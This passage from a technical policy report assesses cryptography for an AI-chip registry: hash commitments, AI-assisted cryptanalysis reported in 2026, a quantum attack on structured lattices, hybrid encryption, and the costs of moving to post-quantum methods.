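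Hash functions should hold up best of the computational options. A quantum computer could in theory search 2^128 possible random values in about 2^64 steps, so commitments meant to last for decades should use 256-bit random values. Leaving out the random value is still a mistake, because people can then guess the contents and check their guesses against the hash. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) includes Scott Aaronson's account of a cryptocurrency executive who recently posted a bare hash of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper, which another person used AI models to guess.

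### The cryptanalysis of 2026

AI systems became good at finding mathematical weaknesses in cryptography during 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for an American post-quantum standard (one designed to withstand quantum computers). HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but an AI model working with one researcher effectively halved its key strength in 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK's designers then withdrew it (Wetmore, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026).

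No registry technique depends on HAWK, and the attack does not work on lattice cryptography in general. It is still a warning against building a new scheme into hardware that will last for years. Anthropic also reported speeding up attacks on Poseidon, the hash function that reduces the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs, by a factor of less than ten. This speedup poses no practical danger, but it is a reason to prefer SHA-256 for Merkle roots that must remain binding for years.

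The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a test of 191 code-breaking tasks, five AI models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and six to 12 of the full-strength ones.

Factoring records at the size of RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, matter little for a registry that uses RSA only for signatures with 2,048-bit keys. RSA keys in common use are at least that long. By the standard formula for the best long-published method, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Factoring records are irrelevant to the security of elliptic curves, lattices, hash functions and secret sharing.

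On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is the most important finding for a registry, but nobody has explained it publicly. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the official American post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government will not identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain it are staying quiet.

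Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the findings, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If Prince is right, the findings affect the first four rows of the table above. A registry that relied on threshold ElGamal would be the most exposed, since it could not protect records that someone had already copied.

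### The attack on structured lattices

Lattice cryptography hides secrets in grids of points with hundreds of dimensions. Structured lattices, unlike unstructured ones, have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes keys smaller and calculations faster. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack that exploits this pattern and is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, puts the cost of attacking even the smallest standard keys at far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks on those keys are cheaper and already far out of reach. The new attack matters because of how its cost grows. If *n* is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the cost grows roughly as

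*n*^(*c* log *n*), for some constant *c*,

which is much slower than exponential growth. The standards keep *n* at 256 and add blocks to increase security, and the attack's cost rises steeply with the number of blocks.

Some private lookup schemes do the reverse, using one block with an *n* of 2,048 or more. The attack gains most in that direction, so CIRG's estimate for the standards does not necessarily apply to these schemes. A cautious registry could use SimplePIR, which relies on unstructured lattices. It was the slowest of the four schemes compared earlier but is still fast enough for customs. CIRG reports no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and other results in the same release strengthened the theory behind them.

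### More cryptography or less

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, sees these discoveries as a reason to use more cryptography (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that confidence in a system should come from its surviving attack, and that AI can help design stronger systems. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, as the article discloses.

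Her argument is persuasive for systems that can be updated, but less comforting for stored records. Finding a flaw in 2030 would help a registry choose better encryption for 2031, but it wouldn't protect a copy that a spy made in 2027. A registry could rely on more than one kind of mathematics, as Ben-Sasson (2026) recommends in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* He considers hash functions more resistant to AI than structured lattices because they have less of a pattern to exploit. Ben-Sasson co-invented STARKs and runs a company based on them, so he has an interest too, but hash functions have withstood public attack for longer than structured lattices.

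### When quantum computers might arrive

A large enough quantum computer would break encryption based on elliptic curves or factoring, using methods known since the 1990s. Google has warned that cryptography needs to be ready by 2029, and Aaronson agreed that this would be wise because capable machines could plausibly exist by then, according to Semafor. The 2029 date is meant for planning and is not a forecast of when the machines will arrive. Even machines that arrived in 2040 would be in time to expose the sites listed in records filed in 2027. Undisclosed weaknesses, which the NSA describes as a threat alongside quantum computing, could expose the sites sooner.

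### Protecting records against later decryption

A registry can combine two assumptions so that an attacker has to break both. The holder agrees on one secret using elliptic curves, *k*₁, and another using lattices, *k*₂, then encrypts the record with

*k* = H(*k*₁, *k*₂).

Encrypting the same record separately with each method and storing both results would let an attacker read the record by breaking only the weaker encryption. For signatures and proofs, the regulator should require one made with each method and accept them only if both are valid. CIRG recommends hybrids of this sort, the highest security level each application can support, and systems that let operators replace algorithms quickly.

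Replacing an algorithm is harder when nobody may read the records. If the custodians decrypted everything to re-encrypt it, they would briefly create a readable list of the records. Instead, holders could refile their records, or the registry could add a second layer of encryption to each old ciphertext without decrypting it. Changing keys regularly helps protect against stolen key shares, but it gives little protection once an attacker can easily break any key.

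Deleting old records limits what a future intruder can copy. For example, a registry might keep transfer histories for five years, then keep only the current holder and a Merkle root. But investigators could then trace older sales only if the holders had kept their own records.

Keeping ciphertexts off public ledgers also helps, because any intelligence service can copy what is published there. Merkle roots of properly randomised commitments are much safer to publish. Public logs of official queries should likewise contain hash commitments rather than encrypted serial numbers.

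### The state and cost of post-quantum versions

A new registry could avoid most migration costs by starting with post-quantum methods. The US government expects to spend $7.1 billion moving its non-national-security systems to such methods, largely because so many older systems depend on the vulnerable algorithms. The estimates below are for the registry of 10 million chips, extrapolated from smaller tests or standard key sizes.

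| Task | Post-quantum version | Estimated cost | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open one record with several custodians | Split each record's key and encrypt the shares using ML-KEM | 3.4 GB of storage, up from 2.8 GB | Standard parts, but no known registry uses them this way |
| Look up 500 seized chips | Garbled circuits in place of the oblivious hash | About 2 minutes, up from 0.05 seconds | Research prototype, which would need a new opening exchange |
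| Hide which entry customs fetches | SimplePIR | 38 seconds and 349 MB for 500 lookups | Research software |
| Add up all holders' counts | Secret sharing over ML-KEM links | Almost nothing extra | In use, though with older links |
| Prove that 300 holders are within the limit | STARKs | About 100 MB a month, up from 0.2 MB | In use elsewhere, but not all versions hide the data |
| Sign 10 million chip records | ML-DSA, a lattice signature standard | 46 GB, up from 0.6 GB | Standard |

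In the first row, each custodian would hold a share of every record's key instead of one share of a single key. Replacing a custodian would mean refreshing 10 million sets of shares. This would be slower, but each custodian's shares would total only about 320 megabytes. Threshold schemes built directly on lattices would avoid this, but they have no official standard yet.

The change that adds the most computation is to the proofs about makers' signatures. If the signatures were quantum-resistant, the holder with 120,000 chips would need days instead of minutes to produce these proofs. A registry could put this change off by having inspectors check signatures on a random sample, because a proof only has to be sound on the day the regulator checks it. Secrecy is more urgent, so the links and the stored records should change first.

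Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Ryan advises organisations that already use the lattice standards to leave them in place for now, because a mistake during a hasty change is more likely to expose data than the new attack is.

The keys inside the chips may be impossible to change. The NSA warns that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys that a device's other checks depend on) can be difficult to update, and that devices bought without quantum-resistant protection may need expensive replacement. If a chip's identity key uses an elliptic curve that someone later breaks, its holder could sell the chip, calculate the private key from the public certificate, and have an ordinary computer answer the inspectors' challenges. Inspectors checking the chip's location would then find the computer in the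 permitted country while the chip was elsewhere. Chip makers would have to put quantum-resistant keys into new models years before a registry needed them, and inspectors would have to examine older chips in person.
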